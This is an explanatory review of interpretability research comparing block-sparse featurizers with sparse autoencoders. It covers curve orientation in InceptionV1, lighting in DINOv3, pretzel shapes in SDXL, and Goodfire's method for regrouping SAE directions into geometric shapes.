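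One block with two directions is enough to represent the circle of curves. A curve at 30 degrees has the codes (0.87, 0.5) and one at 270 degrees has (0, −1). Both have a norm of 1, which indicates that a curve is present, and the position within the block gives its orientation.

The axes within a block are arbitrary, because rotating them and the codes together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a picture of one direction would mean little. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, instead applies PCA to the block's full contribution to the reconstruction and shows the first three components as red, green and blue. The colour at each patch of the resulting heatmap indicates which version of the concept is present. One block in DINOv3 is red at the bottom of an arch and green across the top, both in a viaduct and in a church.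 Another changes colour from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding an object.

The researchers also used MACO to make synthetic pictures for chosen points along paths through one DINOv3 block. The pictures changed gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and image patches from the same parts of the block showed the same change. A single optimised image would have shown only one point on this path. The example demonstrates the method, but we cannot tell from one chosen block how often such paths make sense to viewers.

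#### Do blocks describe the activations better?

In a test on artificial data, the researchers added together points from known shapes, including circles, spheres and rings, and measured how much of each shape's variance one block could recover. The three versions recovered 93 to 97 per cent on average, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues report that blocks also did better when the SAE could choose as many of its best directions as a block contains. But the data matched the assumption behind the blocks, so the test shows that the method works when that assumption is true.

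The true concepts in DINOv3 are unknown, and larger blocks always reconstruct better because they have more freedom. Fel and colleagues therefore compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits when their directions tend to be active together. For example, naming one active block out of four takes 2 bits, while naming two active directions out of eight takes 4.8. But larger blocks need more numbers for each active block. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

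This is better evidence than reconstruction alone, because the measure penalises the extra numbers. The baseline was a block-sparse featurizer with blocks of size one. Unlike a standard SAE, it allows negative codes, so the result does not directly show whether blocks do better than a standard SAE. A shorter description is also not necessarily easier for people to understand.

In DINOv3, a block used only about three dimensions on average, even when it could use 16. That average does not show that a typical concept has three independent properties, because a block can use several dimensions for one property. In InceptionV1, for example, one block was active for curves of every orientation. As a curve turned through a full circle, part of the block's contribution went round once, another part twice and another three times. These parts held 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. If each part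 spreads its variance evenly over two dimensions, the same measure would give 3.4 dimensions for orientation alone.

This result suggests another reading of the "missing" curve detectors that Gorton's SAE found at orientations between those of the known channels. Both the channels and the SAE directions could be samples from one continuous circle. The part that goes round twice per full turn of a curve has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why some known channels respond to both orientations.

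#### Lighting, class labels and pretzels

To test for a concept unrelated to particular objects, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models with the sun in different positions and searched DINOv3's blocks for those that varied with the lighting. One block's norm tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another's tracked the amount of shadow. Both blocks were active for all twelve models, so they do not depend on one object's shape. But a norm is a single number, and an SAE code might track brightness equally well. Running an SAE on the same renders would test the researchers' claim that it would split lighting into many directions.

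Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single directions did, and their heatmaps were smoother. A unit that covers several related directions can achieve both more easily, since it can respond to more of an object.

The most direct evidence that a network uses positions within a block comes from SDXL, a text-to-image model. The researchers prompted SDXL for a pretzel and set one block to different values during generation, which changed how the pretzels twisted and braided. Since the prompt already specified a pretzel, this is evidence that the block affects which kind SDXL draws. Comparing these results with equally large changes in random directions would show how specific the effect is.

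### Putting SAE directions back together

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that a researcher who already has an SAE may not need to replace it, because several of the SAE's directions can together cover a curved shape. Goodfire is the interpretability company that also produced the work on blocks, so the paper qualifies the company's own work.

On artificial data, SAEs represented shapes in three ways, depending on how many directions they used for each activation. At one extreme, every small part of a shape had its own direction. At the other, a few directions served as coordinates for the whole shape, as the four directions do for the circle of curves. In between, each direction covered a region that overlapped with others, and Goodfire found this pattern in real networks. On a curve for temperature, for example, one direction was active at the end for cold weather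 and another at the end for extreme heat. Their labels were roughly right, but neither described the whole scale.

Goodfire recovers the shapes by recording which codes are active on which inputs, grouping codes whose activity is statistically related, and examining the space each group spans. Goodfire found such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B using this method.

The evidence comes from artificial data and a language model, so it shows that regrouping is possible but not how well it works for vision. In the DINOv2 dictionary of 32,000 directions, how often two codes were active together correlated only weakly (0.28) with how similar their directions were, and the codes formed no clear groups. The right groups may be hard to find there. Directions for neighbouring parts of a shape may rarely be active together, while directions for a dog and its lead often are, so a method that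 grouped codes only by joint activity would make mistakes.

If regrouping succeeds, a researcher can arrange the directions' pictures in order along the shape and add photographs that activate two neighbours at once. The two SAEs that divided the circle of curves differently would still give different individual pictures. But both sets of four directions span the same plane, so the dictionaries would agree when compared by group.
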